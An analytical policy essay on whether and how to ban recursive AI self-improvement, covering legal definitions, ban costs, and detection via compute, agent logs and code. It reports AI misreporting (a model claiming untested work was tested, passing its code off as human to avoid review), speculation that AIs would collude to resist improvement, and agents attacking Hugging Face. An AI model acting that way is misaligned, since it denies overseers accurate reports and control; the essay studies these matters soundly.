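In the model, both developers have the same *r*, but real companies disagree about it. Better measurements wouldn't fully resolve this, because *r* combines the chance of disaster with a judgement of how bad it would be compared with the benefits. Suppose two people agree that the chance is 5%. One thinks the disaster would be 10 times as bad as the benefits are good, so *r* is 0.5. The other thinks it would be 100 times as bad, so *r* is 5. They will vote differently even though they agree on the chance of disaster.

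### Doubts that the loop will close

Some critics think a ban on full RSI would forbid something that isn't about to happen. According to a researcher named Yang, cited in Der Spiegel (2026), people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and models are bad at evaluating their own results. If an AI can't tell whether its work is good, self-improvement may stop after one round. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls RSI a speculative concept and points to Anthropic's stock market flotation, planned for the same month as METR's assessment of the company.

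Companies' commercial motive is a good reason to discount their claims, but Conitzer wonders whether any company would advertise by stressing how much damage its product can do. Some evidence also comes from outside the companies. IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, though it also notes that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Zittrain thinks anyone with a firm timetable is "deluded or selling something", which seems right and applies to confident sceptics too. This disagreement is about facts, and time will probably settle it. If the sceptics are correct, a narrow ban would do little good and not much harm, but a broad one would still disrupt ordinary research.

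A more surprising doubt comes from Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would usually have good reason not to. (He uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.)

The usual argument for AI risk has three premises: a very capable system can have almost any goal, nobody knows how to give it the right one, and more resources and less interference help with nearly all goals. Salib observes that these premises also apply to an AI deciding whether to build a more capable AI. Suppose developers reward a system for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. It trains a successor using the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is faster and learns to value that. The factory makes more paper clips, but the first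 system now has a stronger rival for its metal.

Salib supports this with an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys. Researchers then put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected every key before opening the last chest, because it had learned to collect keys as a goal in itself.

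Salib's argument also depends on the order in which AI acquires abilities. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, far fewer can build one, and nobody yet knows how to align one reliably. If AI acquires these abilities in the same order, it will recognize the danger before it can improve itself, and will then wait until it has solved alignment. Salib also thinks that AIs might cooperate to resist improvement more easily than people can. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

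At present they don't have much. Salib's argument is about an AI that decides for itself, but at Anthropic and OpenAI people order the work and agents carry it out. He acknowledges this limit. He excludes narrow tools that people use to improve AI, which he calls a serious danger, and he warns that people could push AI past human level themselves, for instance by running millions of human-level AIs together. If a model refused to build its successor, its developer would presumably treat the refusal as a fault and train it away. The AI in Conitzer's test readily started improving the small model, but that model was too weak to threaten it.

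Salib's argument gives us less reason to worry that an AI will improve itself unprompted, but it doesn't justify letting companies order an AI to do so. One of its premises even supports a ban. If a capable AI can't reliably pass its goals on to its successor, it can't reliably pass on the goals its developers gave it either.

### What a ban would cost

Even a ban that worked would delay some benefits. IFP mentions faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. On that view, a long pause is undesirable in itself, because people would die of diseases that AI might have helped cure.

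A ban could also hold back safety research. A law that forbade AI systems from working on AI would have forbidden Anthropic's experiment in which agents outdid two researchers on a safety problem. Supporters of a narrow ban can reply that people could still use AI in medicine and in safety research that people direct, and would lose only the extra speed that comes from removing people entirely. Nobody knows how large that gain in speed would be, and IFP thinks full automation might only keep progress on its current trend. Even with good estimates, people would disagree about how long the sick should wait for treatments to reduce a risk to everyone.

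Amodei also thinks a halt is infeasible. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that if one company stopped, others would build the same systems nearly as fast, and that if all companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue. His later proposal for a speed limit would slow the work without forbidding it. IFP warns that enforcing limits only in the United States could put American companies behind Chinese ones.

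Bengio answers that the rules must be international. In The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, he compares AI to nuclear weapons and calls for treaties and institutions to govern it. In Conitzer's stag hunt, winning the race brings no benefit if the likely result is a disaster for everybody, but holding back alone doesn't prevent the disaster either. The objection therefore seems sound against a ban in a single country, unless each additional developer adds a lot to the danger or other countries would follow the example. These are questions of fact, though nobody can test them in advance. It is also unclear how careful the careful developers are, since Anthropic has reported security incidents of its own, though they were less complicated than OpenAI's.

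Others fear what a ban would do to the distribution of power. Sceptics suspect large AI companies of supporting regulation because it makes entry more expensive for smaller competitors, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт's *Кръстникът на изкуствения интелект със спешен призив*. Bengio replies that even a voluntary slowdown would cost the large companies enormous sums. This is a decent answer about their motives but a weaker one about the effects, because a licensing system could cost Anthropic billions and still keep out a start-up that can't afford to comply. The danger of abuse is probably greater under Khanna's plan, in which an agency decides who may resume, than under a flat ban, which would leave less to officials' discretion.

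Doing nothing could also concentrate power. IFP describes a company whose internal models get further ahead of the ones it sells, which could give it a large advantage in business, cyber operations or persuasion. Both camps fear concentrated power, but they disagree about whether to fear it more in a government agency or in a company. Evidence about past regulators might change some people's minds, but much of the disagreement is about political values.

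### Whether anyone knows enough to legislate

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts that policymakers know enough about automated AI research. His essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, describes a wide range of possible effects. At the low end, noticeably better models might arrive every one or two months, instead of every three or four as they did then. At the high end, superintelligence might arrive between a few months and a couple of years after automated research begins in earnest. Ball considers both extremes possible but thinks something in between is more likely.

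Ball opposes imposing safety or security standards on frontier models for now because he doubts that officials could design them well and thinks a failed attempt would probably make practices worse. More advanced AI would also change what standards can achieve and what people want from them, so rules written early could become outdated.

But Ball doesn't want the public to trust the companies blindly. No trusted body checks whether they follow the safety plans that state laws require them to publish. Within a day of an OpenAI release in February, an advocacy group accused the company of breaking California's law, and the two sides were left to argue about it online. Ball would have private organizations verify companies' claims under federal supervision, much as accounting firms audit accounts. Insurers could require this verification as a condition of coverage, without a new statute. (He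 advises an AI insurance start-up and holds a small stake in it.) He admits that the verifiers could become too friendly with the industry, or that the checks could become a formality.

Ball's objection works better against detailed standards than against a ban. Officials have to know how to make self-improving AI safe before they can write a good standard for it, but they can forbid it until someone else works that out while knowing much less, as long as they can define what they are banning. Ball and Conitzer both start from how little is known. Ball concludes that government should hold off, while supporters of a ban can use Conitzer's paper to argue that companies should.

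Waiting to learn more is sensible if mistakes are reversible, but if one failed round of RSI could do permanent damage, there may be no chance to apply the lesson. The likelihood of such damage is a factual question, while how much weight to give a small chance of it is a value judgment. Ball was also writing in February, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack is some evidence that trusting companies with the details is riskier than it appeared then.

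### Measuring and preparing first

IFP looks for policies that make sense whoever is right about the danger of automating AI research. Its August 2026 report responds to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "pace" automated AI development. IFP finds good evidence that companies are automating their research, but much less evidence of how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. It therefore recommends acting only against serious and irreversible harms, and choosing measures that have few downsides if the danger never arrives. It doesn't want to slow the spread of existing AI, put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

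Under IFP's approach to pacing, the government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky, and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and researchers into safety work or useful applications of its existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than it is today.

The report makes 23 recommendations, and most of them are preparation for that moment:

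- Companies would voluntarily publish far more about their automation, such as how often people review AI's work and how much computing goes to experiments that AI designed. Congress would require disclosure only about risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how models should behave, and would protect whistleblowers.
- CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, would get at least $84 million a year, place staff inside the companies and draft guidelines with risk thresholds. Other agencies would get clearer roles, and the intelligence agencies would watch foreign AI development more closely.
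- Government and industry would develop technology for checking that others are keeping to an agreement, including a data centre that outsiders could fully verify.
- Federal agencies would invest in defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.
- The United States would try to extend its lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection of model weights, and more electricity and data centres.
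- It would also work on joint guidelines with China and with other countries' AI institutes.

Much of this would be worth doing even if the sceptics are right about RSI. IFP also argues that a government with no plan is more likely to panic after a disaster and do something crude, such as banning new data centres. But the plan is somewhat at odds with its purpose, because more electricity and data centres would give American companies more time relative to China but would also give them more computing power to automate research.

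Supporters of a ban will find the plan weak on the point that matters most to them, because crossing a threshold would trigger only "consideration" of moving resources, and IFP says that nobody need follow the guidelines to the letter. In IFP's most worrying scenario, jumps in capability as large as the one with Claude Mythos arrive every week or even every day. Officials could hardly consider anything at that speed, and IFP itself asks how long they would have.

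Bengio could accept most of the 23 recommendations, since an international ban would also need thresholds and a way to check compliance. According to the companies, full RSI isn't happening yet, so both his ban and IFP's plan would let them keep working much as they do now. The two policies would differ once a company was ready to remove people from the process. The ban would require the company to keep them involved until the law changed, while IFP's plan would let it go ahead unless the government found a reason to intervene and did so in time.

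## Writing a definition of the forbidden act

To stop companies from removing people from AI research, a legislature would have to define that act in words that a company can follow and a court can apply. An engineer needs to know in advance whether she may leave agents running experiments overnight, and a prosecutor needs to be able to prove a violation from logs, emails and testimony. The definition should also cover the conduct that makes RSI dangerous without banning the automated tools that AI researchers have used for years.

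Researchers didn't write their definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) for courts. *ReSI* (2026), a paper on automating safety research, repeats the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between systems that modify themselves, systems that improve themselves within a fixed algorithm, and systems that improve themselves recursively, with each version better at optimizing the versions after it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with a similar idea, that RSI expands a system's capacity to improve and not only its performance at tasks. This is sensible theory, but a prosecutor would have to prove that model B was better at building model C than model A had been at building model B. That evidence wouldn't exist until the company had already trained C.

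### Fair notice and state of mind

In the United States, a criminal law that is too vague violates the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required contractors on public works to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality", because people of ordinary intelligence would have to guess what the words meant. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court also stressed the danger that a vague law lets the police decide whom to arrest.

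*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is probably the most useful case for AI. Congress had set longer sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, estimate its risk, and decide whether that risk was high enough. The Supreme Court found this test hopelessly uncertain, but saw no general problem with juries judging the risk of what a defendant actually did.

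A ban on work that "materially advances" AI toward superintelligence would run into similar trouble, because a jury would have to estimate how far AI is from something nobody has built. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly those words in a draft treaty. The draft can use them because a treaty binds governments and later articles give the phrase numerical limits. Each government would still have to write its own criminal law.

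Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that companies can look up the rules or ask officials what they mean, and that civil penalties do less harm than criminal ones. An AI law could build on this by letting developers ask for a binding ruling before starting a project. English judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament, but in *R v Rimmington* (2005) the House of Lords affirmed that people must be able to know beforehand what conduct is criminal.

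Most serious crimes also require a guilty state of mind. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many American states have drawn on, lists purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Under the code, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would act.

Prosecutors would struggle to prove that an executive was reckless about a catastrophe, because experts disagree enormously about the risk and the executive could cite those who think it is small. Recklessness about a plainer fact is easier to prove. If the law forbade training runs that no person had reviewed, and a manager ignored two messages warning that the review system was down, the prosecutor would only have to show that the manager knew runs might be going ahead without review and carried on anyway.

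### Outcome and purpose

A legislature could define the offence by the kind of system that results. For example, a clause could read: *No person shall develop or operate an AI system that can, without human help, produce a system more capable than itself.* This covers a dangerous system however the company built it, including by methods legislators hadn't thought of, but not the rounds of automated research that lead up to it.

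The words "more capable" would be the hardest part of the definition to apply in court. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that there is no agreed way to measure AI's consequential capabilities on a single scale. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, points out that two systems can have the same average score even though one is consistent and the other solves harder problems but sometimes fails badly. He reports that even in chess, where the score is clear, it takes more than 10,000 games to confirm that a new program is 1% better. In his example, the new version wins 5,050 games and loses 4,950. If the two programs were equally good, the new one would still do at least that well about one time in six, so this result falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

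Large improvements would be easier to prove, but a company could avoid creating the evidence. If nobody asks a model to build a successor from start to finish, nobody can show that it is able to. A company could also divide the work among several specialized models, none of which could do all of it. To close such gaps, the Sanders–Casar summary includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level, but then experts would have to argue in court about modifications nobody has made.

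A corporate lawyer makes a more basic objection in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on LessWrong. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.) Some campaigners want to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction, but if the offence depends on that outcome, nobody can prove a violation until it is too late to enforce the ban. The lawyer would instead ban measurable precursors, such as a demonstrated ability to replicate without help, and would impose strict liability, under which the state needn't prove a guilty state of mind. European data protection law already works somewhat like this, since a company can face a fine for poor security even if it didn't intend a data breach.

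The objection is decisive against a law that applies only after the harm occurs, but weaker against one based on what a system *could* do. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and an evaluator might in principle establish that capability without anyone dying. Evidence of it would be hard to get, so the draft relies on limits that an inspector can measure.

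As precedent, the lawyer cites nuclear agreements with exact thresholds, such as 8 kg of plutonium or a missile that carries 500 kg for 300 km. But the plutonium figure is a planning quantity that international inspectors use to decide how closely to watch a facility, and the missile figures come from a voluntary export-control arrangement. Still, these examples show that governments can agree on a number before they agree on exactly where the danger begins.

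Strict liability would also be awkward with long prison sentences. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant owned a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically. The Supreme Court required proof that he knew it could do so, partly because the offence carried up to ten years in prison. The Sanders–Casar bill would allow twenty. Congress can remove the requirement to prove knowledge if it says so clearly, but strict liability is better suited to fines and the loss of a licence.

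One reply to the lawyer is that a campaign slogan needn't be as exact as a statute. People called the 1994 federal law an assault weapons ban, but its text named particular models and gave a test for others. The ban covered semi-automatic rifles that could take a detachable magazine and had at least two of five listed features, such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. The law also banned new magazines that held more than ten rounds.

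Manufacturers responded to that test by removing features and selling rifles that fired just as fast. The magazine limit addressed the danger more directly, because it affected how long a person could shoot before reloading, but people could still own and sell the older magazines. Congress let the whole law expire in 2004. A list of AI precursors could fail in the same way if it named features that a developer can remove without losing the ability to automate research.

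Legislators could define the act by the developer's aim instead: *No person shall use an AI system for the purpose of creating a more capable successor to it.* This covers even the earliest experiments, before anything works, and exempts a hospital that uses AI to read scans. But it doesn't cover a company that sets out to make a cheaper model and happens to get a better one. Managers could also appear to comply by describing every project as a cost saving or a product for customers, and most employees could truthfully say they were only working on one component.

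Scher and colleagues deal with this by presuming that anyone who develops AI without authorization and beyond their draft's limits aims to create superintelligence. An American prosecutor probably couldn't use that rule. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not instruct jurors to presume a defendant's intent, because the state must prove every element of a crime. Congress could instead drop the purpose test and punish the unauthorized training itself.

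### Activity and human involvement

An engineer would find a list of forbidden tasks the easiest rule to follow. Such a rule might read, "No developer shall let an AI system write or alter the training code, data, objectives or settings of a frontier model." She can check the list before she assigns an agent a task, and a court can compare it with the logs.

But this would forbid a lot of ordinary work. Anthropic already has Claude write most of its code, and some of the automation is much older than today's agents. Genewein and colleagues count automated tuning of training settings, automated search for better network designs, and AI-assisted chip design among the weak improvement loops already in use. The clause as written wouldn't cover chip design, though better chips also help produce better models.

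A company could technically comply by having an agent describe a change and an engineer type it in. It could also let agents do their research on small models, which the clause doesn't cover, and then apply the results to a large one. Any list also goes out of date. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how inspectors could check a research ban, takes no position on where the boundary of forbidden research should lie. That is reasonable in a paper about verification, but someone would still have to draw the boundary.

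Drug law has a partial answer to outdated lists. Chemists can alter a banned drug slightly and sell the result, so Congress let the attorney general ban a new substance temporarily while officials complete the usual process. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Scher and colleagues would give similar powers to the head of their treaty's technical body, who could immediately change the boundaries of restricted research for thirty days if waiting posed a security risk. They would also limit training runs above 10^22 operations to a list of *approved* techniques. This would stop companies from evading the rules by inventing new techniques, but it would also keep them from trying new safety techniques at that scale until the body approved them.

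A rule about human involvement would regulate who approves changes rather than which tasks AI systems may do: *No developer shall let an AI system make a material change to a frontier model, or to an AI system that helps build one, unless a person has reviewed and approved the change.* This is close to the narrow ban Bengio wants, and most assisted RSI would remain lawful.

It is hard to decide how little human involvement is too little. Conitzer's working group on the conditions for starting RSI had to ask whether a process is still RSI if people only supply more hardware or approve each step. In Burtsev's model, the share of AI's research gains that reaches the next AI model can be high even with many people in the process, provided that they evaluate and integrate the work efficiently. This suggests that counting the people involved won't settle the question. A company could employ hundreds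 of reviewers and still have a self-sustaining loop. The reviewers would be able to stop the loop, which matters a lot for safety, but requiring them wouldn't necessarily slow it down.

A clause that leaves review undefined also lets people approve changes without examining them. If AI agents propose 400 changes a day and one employee spends eight hours approving them, she has 72 seconds for each. A better clause would define review, for instance by requiring that the reviewer have the authority to refuse, enough time to understand the change, and a duty to record her reasons. A court could then judge whether someone who had approved 20,000 changes and refused none had actually reviewed them.

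### Compute and rate of progress

Compute thresholds avoid nearly all of these arguments about words. A court can use arithmetic to apply the rule *No person shall carry out a training run of more than 10^25 operations*. The rule covers the large runs that produce frontier models, whether people or agents designed them, but doesn't cover better algorithms, improvements to a harness, or self-improvement among smaller models.

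A company could stop one run at 9.9 × 10^24 operations and call the next one a new project. Scher and colleagues try to prevent such evasion with a draft that bans training above 10^24 operations and limits further training of a finished model to 10^23, so a company couldn't keep adding to an old one. The draft counts operations in two ways and uses the higher figure, which keeps companies from lowering their total by changing the number format. It also limits unmonitored clusters to the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. They estimate that a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24.

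These details make the rule harder to evade, but it still doesn't define self-improvement. Better algorithms and data also make models trained at the threshold more capable every year, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If the legislature never lowered the threshold, the law would gradually permit what it was meant to forbid.

A limit on the rate of progress comes closest to what worries people about a runaway loop: *No developer shall train a frontier model if its models' scores on the official index have risen by more than the permitted number of points in the past twelve months.* Because this rule depends on past scores, a company could know before each run whether it may start. The rule would apply whatever had caused the speed-up, so it would also stop a company that had only bought more chips or hired better researchers. It would miss gains that hadn't yet shown up in the scores.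 Burtsev's model includes a delay between an improvement in capability and the faster research that results, so the conduct that mattered could fall outside the year that the regulator measured.

The measurements may not be good enough for a court. If the law had set the limit at double the earlier pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic couldn't have shown whether the company broke it, because the margin of error extended well above and below the limit. A company near the limit could also leave its best internal model off the index until the following year, or train it to do slightly worse on the official tests.

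### Five cases

The illustrative clauses give very different results when applied to the same facts. Suppose a company is preparing its next frontier model, whose main training run will take 5 × 10^25 operations.

- An agent fixes a bug in the library that will train the new model, and an engineer reviews the fix.
- A research agent rewrites its own standing instructions after failing at some tasks. Nobody reviews the changes.
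- An automated search trains 200 small models, using 10^23 operations on each, and passes the best settings straight to the new model's training plan.
- Agents write practice tasks for the new model, and people approve them.
- Agents choose the design, prepare the data, launch the main run and evaluate the result, with no human review.

The table shows whether each clause would forbid what the company did.

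| Case | Outcome | Purpose | Activity | Human involvement | Compute | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent fixes a bug | No | Arguably | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent rewrites its instructions | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Search tunes settings | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the trials count as one run | No |
| Agents write tasks, people approve | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
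| Agents run the whole pipeline | Yes, if the new model is more capable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if scores have already risen too fast |

The outcome column is based on the assumption that nothing in the first four cases shows the company has a system able to build its own successor. If the agents that ran the whole pipeline also fixed the bug, the company would break the outcome rule merely by operating them, even if they never again did anything more ambitious than fixing a bug.

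The agent that rewrites its instructions looks most like the popular idea of self-improving AI, but only the human-involvement rule covers it. Scher and colleagues exclude such changes from their definition of frontier methods because prompting doesn't alter a trained model's parameters. That seems right for one agent with a text file that anyone can read, but less obviously right for a thousand research agents that share their revised instructions.

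More of the rules cover the settings search than cover the agents that write training tasks. It should be the other way round, because automated searches of this kind are old and fairly routine, while the tasks influence what the next model learns to do and could pass on the current model's faults. The search probably counts as an "AI system" under the draft treaty, whose definition includes systems that learn from experience and improve their performance, but Scher and colleagues admit that this wording may be too broad and ought to exclude things like spellcheckers. They also treat a large search that updates a model's parameters as a training run. If a court added up the 200 trials, they would come to 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the limit in the illustrative clause.

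The activity and human-involvement rules lead to opposite results for the practice tasks, and better drafting would not reconcile them. People who think humans can supervise AI research will want to allow the tasks, while those who think human approval is mostly a formality will want to forbid them.

### The survey's categories as legal tests

Chen and colleagues faced a similar classification problem in their survey, though their categories carried no legal consequences. They sort self-improving systems by *who validates* each change (a person, an automatic test whose results people audit, or nobody) and by *what* improves (the system's behaviour in use, its weights through training, the evaluator that defines "better", or the research process itself).

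Asking what improves would make a poor legal test. An agent's new instructions clearly belong under behaviour in use, but practice tasks for the next model could fall under either training or research. Chen and colleagues say that every category has borderline papers. One person did all the sorting and correcting, so nobody has shown that two people applying the categories would agree. A defendant, unlike researchers trying to explain their work, would also have every reason to argue for a more convenient category.

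A better question for a court is who validated a change, because witnesses and approval records can help to answer it. This question separates the practice tasks from the fully automated pipeline, the distinction that supporters of a narrow ban care about. A statute would have to specify how much checking the middle category requires, because a company that checks one result in a thousand could say that it audits the outcomes.

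Copying the survey's main distinction, between bounded and open-ended improvement, into law would be dangerous. The company in the last case could set an outside benchmark in advance, let agents do everything else, and argue that its loop was bounded.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues consider a system most consequential when it rewrites its own definition of "better" with no human review. A legislature could pass a narrower ban that covers only such systems. This would affect little published research, because very few of the surveyed papers study closed loops of any kind. The effect on work inside the large companies is unknown, since the survey could cover only what they publish.

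Chen and colleagues also admit that their categories can't record a system's history. A system that improves its outputs, then its evaluator and then its research methods appears as three unrelated entries. A statute that judged each act separately would miss the same connection, and a company could build the whole loop from individually lawful steps. The US federal racketeering statute deals with this problem by punishing a *pattern* of crimes, which requires at least two related acts within ten years. But those acts are already crimes, while most steps in AI research are innocent, so prosecutors would need some other way to tell a forbidden pattern from ordinary research.

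Combining two of the rules may work better than any one of them: *No developer shall begin a training run of more than 10^25 operations unless people have reviewed and approved its code, data, objectives and settings.* Of the five cases, only the fully automated pipeline would clearly break this rule. The settings search would be lawful as long as somebody approved its result before the main run. The compute threshold gives a court a definite event to examine, and the review requirement spares companies whose staff still supervise the work. A company could still automate everything below the threshold, or approve each run without understanding it. A legislature could reduce the first problem by lowering the threshold, but it would then have to regulate many more developers, and careless approval would remain possible.

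## Detecting self-improvement in general-purpose agent systems

However a legislature defined recursive self-improvement, someone would have to notice when a company broke the ban. This is hard because the forbidden act consists of ordinary software work. An agent improving a frontier model reads files, edits code, runs tests and tries again when they fail, just as an agent building a shopping website does, often with the same tools. Huang, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, lists the infrastructure behind AI research, including code repositories, test harnesses, data pipelines, experiment trackers and clusters of chips. Many software companies that never train a frontier model have most of these too. He calls the boundary between writing product code and speeding up AI research porous, because the pace of research is often limited by how fast someone can build the tool to test an idea.

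### One task and four observers

Suppose an engineer has a program running on 256 rented chips, and the chips spend a third of their time waiting for data. She asks a coding agent to fix this. The harness on her computer collects the relevant files from the company's repository and sends them, with her request, to the model provider. The model returns edits and a command to run. The harness makes the edits, runs the tests, and submits a short trial on the rented chips to the company's scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines. The agent reads the timings and keeps trying until the chips are busy nearly all the time. A colleague then reviews the change and adds it to the repository.

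The fix could be much the same whether the program forecasts the weather, searches for drug molecules or trains a frontier model. The table shows what each party would normally know about it. The chip owner is listed separately because cloud providers sometimes lease chips from another company.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Power use, faults, and which chips are busy | Who the final customer is and what the program does |
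| Cloud provider | The customer's account and bill, the number of chips, how long they run, and how much data moves between them | The code and data, where encryption or the contract keeps the provider out |
| Model provider | The request, the files and test results that the harness sends, and the model's replies | What the program is for, unless the text reveals it, and what the company does with the edits |
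| Employer | The code, agent logs, scheduler records, budget and purpose | Little, though no manager reads all of it |

The employer knows the purpose, but it is also the party a ban would regulate. A cloud provider could connect the busy chips to a customer, and a model provider could connect the customer to a question about loading data, but neither has the other's records. A law could make them pool their records, but the government would then have a detailed picture of every business that rents chips and uses agents, nearly all of which have nothing to do with frontier AI.

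Outsiders know even less about what happens at the companies where self-improvement has gone furthest. When an Anthropic engineer gives Claude a task, Anthropic is both the model provider and the employer. Cloud providers still see some of the computing, but each may see only part of it. Anthropic trains and serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to the investor video that Willison transcribed.

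### Computation and spending

The amount of computation is the easiest signal to collect, because cloud providers already meter it for billing. A large training run also has a recognizable pattern. Thousands of chips work in step for weeks and exchange data at regular intervals, whereas the load on a service that answers customers' questions rises and falls with their waking hours. A regulator could learn from this that a company was probably training a large model, without reading any of its code. This monitoring poses little risk to privacy but a moderate risk to trade secrets, since competitors could infer something about the next product from the size and timing of a run.

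Detecting a large training run doesn't show whether people or agents designed it, so a regulator that treated every large run as suspected self-improvement would constantly be investigating every frontier developer.

It would also miss research on small models. *Recursive Self-Improvement* (Schmid) describes autoresearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for a few minutes, and keeps the change only if the model makes smaller errors on held-out data. In about 700 experiments, the agent found about 20 changes that carried over. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. At five minutes each, 700 experiments would take about 58 hours on one machine, which a cloud provider would have no reason to notice.

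Successful self-improvement can even reduce the computing that a monitor sees. In the investor video, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown describes "compute multipliers", methods for training an equally good model with less computing. He says Claude will be able to discover such methods entirely by itself. If it discovered a 4x multiplier, the company could train an equally good model with a quarter of the chips, and a regulator watching only the chips might think the company had slowed down.

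A regulator could learn more about how a company works from its spending on experiments, particularly if its accounts separate the cost of agents from the cost of training. The jump in OpenAI researchers' spending on agents in the summer of 2026 would have caught a regulator's attention, but the figures alone wouldn't have explained it. A new model or a higher internal price for the old one could have caused it. A budget broken down by project would answer more of these questions, but it would also show which lines of research the company considers promising. Companies would presumably fight harder to keep that information secret than the size of their training runs.

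### Requests, logs and code

The content of requests reveals the subject of the work much better than computing use does. For example, few organizations need to ask how to divide a model among 10,000 chips. But most requests in AI research probably don't mention AI, since researchers also need to fix file paths, draw charts and speed up databases. A filter that looked for mentions of AI would miss these requests, and it would also flag a lot of harmless work, because students, hobbyists and safety researchers ask many questions about training models.

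A provider also has to scan everyone's requests to find the few that matter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says the automated checks on its Fable models cover everything the model reads, including its memory, files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 with Trust-Based AI Access* reports that Anthropic also decided to keep the traffic of its most capable class of models for 30 days, though it promised not to train new models on it. A company whose requests contain unreleased source code therefore has to place a lot of trust in a supplier that may also be a competitor.

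Agent logs record each step an agent takes, including the files it reads, the commands it runs, the experiments it launches and when a person steps in. They are probably the best evidence for enforcing a rule that requires human approval. They also contain passwords, customer data and research ideas, and reveal a good deal about how individual employees spend their day.

Logs mislead when an inspector relies on the agent's own account of what it did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a case in which Claude said it had tested some work end to end when it hadn't, and another in which it reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly. Huang recommends keeping the raw logs as well as the summaries, and making the logs tamper-evident, so that nobody can alter them without leaving a trace. This would solve the problem of unreliable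 summaries, but somebody would still have to read a great many logs.

The code repository shows what changed, when, and under whose name. An inspector could use it to estimate how much of the training code AI had written and to check whether anyone had reviewed it. But the names aren't reliable, because engineers can submit an agent's code as their own. Anthropic also lists a case in which Claude tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Even accurate names wouldn't show who had the idea behind a change. Source code is among a developer's most valuable secrets, so any inspector who needed it would probably have to read it on the company's premises.

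No one seems to have published error rates for any of these signals as tests of self-improvement. One company has tried something similar on its customers, though, and published an estimate of how many would be affected.

### The Claude Fable 5 safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which at first only vetted partners could use, but Anthropic added classifiers, which are programs that categorize requests and trigger a response to risky ones. Most of them covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's output). The system card also described a safeguard against helping with "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model), such as building pretraining pipelines, building infrastructure to train a model across many machines, and designing AI chips.

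Anthropic connected this safeguard to self-improvement, citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". It also worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It said it was uncertain how severe these risks were. It noted that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but that this does little to stop the people most willing to break the terms.

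In the other categories, Fable 5 handed the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes in full the original wording on the safeguard for frontier development, which worked differently. Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively, and the user wouldn't know. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, or applying a small amount of extra training. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. This estimate doesn't show how often the safeguard would act correctly.

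Anthropic explained its reasons for secrecy only after the public objected. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

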